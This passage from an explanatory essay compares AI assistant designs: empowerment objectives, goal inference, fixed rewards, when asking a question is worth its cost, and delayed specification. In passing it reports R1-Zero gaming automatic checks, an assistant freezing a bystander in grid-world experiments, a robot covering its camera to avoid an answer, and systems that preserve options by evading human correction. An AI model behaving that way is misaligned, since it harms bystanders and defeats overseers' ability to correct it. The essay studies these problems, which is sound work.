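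Ellis and colleagues tested this with 18 programmers, who didn't know which assistant they were using. The alternative was an untrained model whose suggestions the researchers had cut off at 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
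| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The programmers seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less and didn't make decisions for them. Empower doesn't need ratings, questions or a guess about the programmer's goal, which makes it much easier to train than an assistance game. But the study covered only two competitive programming problems, and the untrained model is a weak baseline. The study also doesn't show how Empower compares with an assistant that infers the goal or asks about it.

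The Minecraft results suggest what such an assistant might add. Laidlaw and colleagues' autocomplete assistant also acted only when it was confident about the human's next move, and saved the human about 5 actions out of 245. AssistanceZero saved 66 by planning from a prediction of the whole house. The comparison is loose, since Empower chooses its stopping points more carefully and writing code is a different task. Still, an assistant that leaves every real choice to the person can't save them much work when most of the work is making choices it could have inferred.

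Empowering one person can take power from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

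| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant trying to empower the user stayed on the bystander's goal. An assistant that inferred the user's goal was no safer, and it was much worse once it could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that this second assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

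Neither assistant's objective included the bystander, so neither was optimized to protect them. Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, and the designers had to decide how much weight to give each person.

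## What interaction costs, and when a fixed reward is the better choice

An assistant that learns during a task needs a model of the person, a planner that can handle uncertainty, and some of the person's time. A system with a fixed reward can operate without any of these during the task. For many tasks, avoiding these requirements is worth more than anything the assistant could learn.

### Where one-shot designs do best

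The case for a fixed reward is strongest when a machine can check success. A program can verify that a list is in order, that a proof is valid or that White has won. If that is all people want from the task, there is nothing left to ask them. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) puts it, an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the system's beliefs, nor what it is allowed to do, nor the value of its actions. (Asking might still be polite.)

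Automatic checks also spare people the work of rating each attempt. DeepSeek trained its 2025 model R1-Zero on rewards from programs that checked answers to maths problems and ran code against tests. Models can game such checks, and R1-Zero did so more than any other model in Thaman's benchmark. But a loophole in a check is fairly easy to fix once someone notices it, as with the timer in the CUDA-L1 project, and it is much easier to find than a wrong assumption about why people choose soup.

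Designers can inspect a fixed reward before using it. They can list a few hundred dinners, see how the reward ranks them and run the planner in a simulated kitchen. An assistant that asks questions is harder to inspect because its behaviour also depends on what people tell it. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the assistant might act differently after each one. But inspection works best when the reward is a short formula. A reward model with billions of parameters is about as hard to read as the chatbot it trains, and no list of test dinners covers every situation.

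A system with a fixed reward is also more predictable. If it spoils a dinner, engineers can reproduce the failure by recreating the situation, without reconstructing months of conversations. New evidence can't make its reward worse either, as it did for the robot whose model left out the soup tins.

A fixed reward can also be reused. Suppose that getting a reward right takes 5,000 units of effort, and that 1,000 kitchens use it for 100 evenings each. That is 0.05 units per evening, far less effort than a question every night would take. Reuse works for preferences that the kitchens share, such as not starting fires, but not for preferences that vary by person and evening, such as whether someone wants soup.

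Planning also takes less computation with a fixed reward, because the problem is an ordinary MDP with no hidden goal. Approximations such as REVOIR make it practical to plan with a hidden goal, but they still require a lot of computation for each question. In one experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used five guesses about the user and five candidate questions. Trying every question under every guess would take 25 simulated answers, each followed by a new estimate of what the user wants.

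Dragan and He (2020) observe in *Assistive Robust Reward Design* that AI systems treat rewards as fixed, whereas designers write them iteratively, testing version 1.0 and then moving on to 2.0 and 3.0. An assistant should therefore be compared with a series of tested rewards. Such a series works well if preferences change slowly and each version does little harm before it is replaced.

### What a question costs the person

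So far the penalty for asking a question has been a single number, usually 1. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits it into separate penalties for the interruption when a question arrives, the time it takes to answer, and the delay to the task.

The interruption can be the largest burden of answering an AI's questions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites findings that software developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. At those rates, six separate questions in a day would take up at least an hour of bug fixing, or three to six hours of architecture or security work. Asking all six in one message might require only one recovery, which is a good reason to group them.

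Supervising several agents adds to the strain. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Of those who used AI, 14% reported mental fatigue, and the people most at risk were using several tools or overseeing several agents. Because the survey relied on workers' own reports, it is better evidence of how the work feels than of how many mistakes it causes.

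People also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but the off-switch game assumed a human who considers each proposal, which an agent can't count on if its user has switched approvals off.

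### When a question is worth its price

The robot should ask a question when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking, measured in units of reward. In the example with the four dishes and the last tomatoes, asking "soup or salad?" raised the expected reward from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, so the robot should ask if the burden is below 9. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, the gain falls to 6, so the burden must be below 6.

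A quick way to get the 9 is to start with the loss on a salad evening, when using the pot gives −20 and the right action would have given 10. That loss is 30, and salad has a probability of 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this quantity expected regret and proposes that people also use it to decide when to ask a question. They ask when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could get with full information.

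Now suppose that the interruption and the answer each cost 1, and that every minute of delay to dinner costs another 0.5.

| Situation | Gain | Price | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is in the kitchen | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| They will reply in 20 minutes, and the robot can only wait | 9 | 12 | No |
| They will reply in 20 minutes, and the robot has 10 minutes of other work | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| They are in an important meeting | 9 | 20 | No |
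| They are in the meeting, but the answer will hold for three evenings | 27 | 20 | Yes |
| They are in the kitchen, but want soup on 95% of evenings | 1.5 | 2 | No |

The third row illustrates a result from Wang and colleagues. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier, because the person may reply while it works. The fifth row applies when the robot wouldn't otherwise learn the answer. If the person's face at the first dinner would reveal it, asking gains only 9 and isn't worth the interruption. In the last row, a robot with a fixed reward for soup does better than one that asks every night.

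Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes as well as the system's confidence, so the popular rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold leaves out something important. Suppose a system is 70% sure of its guess and can learn the right answer by asking, for a penalty of 1 point. If a correct guess is worth 1 point, asking raises the expected score by only 0.3 points before the penalty, so the system should guess. If a correct guess is worth 10 points, asking adds 3 points before the penalty, so the system should ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks that included guessing an animal for 1 point, diagnosing a disease for 10, choosing flights and shopping online. Asking only when the expected gain (the value of information) exceeded the penalty matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions,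 without any tuning.

The robot might also find the answer without asking, perhaps in an old shopping list. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, Wang and colleagues give the probability that the next one succeeds as

pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance of finding the answer is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second if the first fails, and 14% on the third if both fail. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never written down, so at some point the robot should stop searching and either ask or act.

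When several agents share one person, a question from one agent also delays the others. If nine others are waiting and each loses 1 per minute, a question that takes a minute to answer causes them a total loss of 9, which cancels the whole gain from asking about the tomatoes. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its losses were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and they were 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know the relevant probabilities, and both conditions would be hard to arrange in an office.

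### Learning first and inspecting the result

A commenter asked Ivan Vendrov, whose defence of reward uncertainty came up earlier, why designers should give a prior to a powerful system that is already acting if the prior is good enough to learn what people want. Designers could instead do the learning first, examine the learned preferences and only then deploy the system. This would avoid the mistakes the system might make before it had learned much. In an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano likewise grants that for many tasks, an expert can demonstrate in one phase and an agent can carry out the task in a later one.

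Vendrov agreed that designers should learn as much as they can in advance and inspect the result. He added that they should still deploy the system with whatever uncertainty remains, because they are unlikely to remove all of it.

The remaining uncertainty usually makes little difference. Suppose that careful study raises the probability of soup to 0.99. Asking about the tomatoes then gains only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, which is less than the 2 lost by asking, so the robot acts exactly as it would with a fixed reward. But if the robot is considering an action that would make the person lose 10,000 in the 1% case, asking gains up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, and a robot designed to round 0.99 up to 1 would never ask.

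This reply seems right for systems that will face such decisions, and it largely meets the objection, since the inspection still takes place. But inspectors must also check how the system will update its beliefs, as well as what it believes now, and a faulty model of the human could undo their work after deployment.

### Mixed designs

One compromise is to give the system a fixed reward and allow it to ask questions. Permission alone achieves little, because a planner that treats its reward as certain assigns no value to an answer and may even avoid getting one, as the robot that covered its camera did.

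The system therefore needs a separate rule for when to ask, such as "stop before anything irreversible". Christiano suggests that a system could also learn such rules from humans, who would obviously say no if asked whether a robot should avoid people to escape correction. He considers this less principled than planning with uncertainty, but easier to use in systems with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

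Coding agents already work in roughly this way. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, and Anthropic also trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous. In a sample of cases where it stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. In a separate sample, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This favours letting agents act first and accept corrections on most steps, and having them ask before the few that people can't undo.

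Another compromise is *delayed specification*. Here the system has no way to learn its true reward for now, but someone will tell it later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to a driver with no passenger, who waits where many likely customers are close by, and to a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. He proves that the best policy balances the average reward now against the ability to pursue many possible rewards later. If the chance of being told is the same at every step, p, the system can plan as if its reward in state s were

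(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V\*(s)]

where V\*(s) is the most the system could achieve from s once it knew R, and both averages run over the possible rewards. It also has to replace its discount factor γ with (1 − p)γ. The problem is then an ordinary MDP.

For the tomatoes, suppose that each minute there is a chance p that the person calls to say what they want, and that each minute of waiting multiplies the final reward by 0.9. Using the pot now is worth 1. Leaving the tomatoes alone until the call is worth

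10 × 0.9p ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

which is 4.7 if p is 0.1 but only 0.8 if p is 0.01. The robot should keep its options open if the chance is above about 1.2% per minute.

Turner tested the idea in two small grid worlds with a method that penalizes a system for changing how well it could pursue randomly chosen goals. He scored the system on 1,000 random rewards, each of which took effect halfway through the task. It beat an ordinary reward maximizer on 78% of the rewards in a world where it could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In a world where it could bump into a person, it beat the maximizer on only 49%, though its average score was slightly higher than the maximizer's.

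Turner points out that keeping options open can itself be dangerous, because a system that shares its surroundings with people may preserve its options by preventing them from correcting it or by moving out of their reach. His model excludes this by assuming that nothing the system does affects when it learns its reward. Designers also have to specify the range of rewards the system should prepare for, which brings back the problem of the missing oak.

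The table compares a fixed reward, the mixed designs and an assistant that plans with the whole distribution.

| | Fixed reward | Mixed design | Full assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a machine can check | Best choice if the check is sound | Seldom needs to ask | Adds cost for little gain |
| Inspection before deployment | Easiest, if the reward is simple | Must include the rules for asking or the range of later rewards | Must include the prior, the human model and the response to each answer |
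| Predictability | Same reward until the next version | Changes after an answer or a new instruction | Changes with every piece of evidence |
| Reuse over many tasks | Cheap for preferences that people share | Shared reward with local exceptions | Can reuse answers while they stay true |
| Computing cost | Lowest | Low to moderate | Highest |
| Human attention during the task | None | When a rule requires it, or once to state the reward | Whenever an answer is worth more than its price |
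| If the reward is wrong | Error lasts until the next version | Person can correct it if a rule triggers in time | Evidence can correct it if Θ and the human model are good enough |
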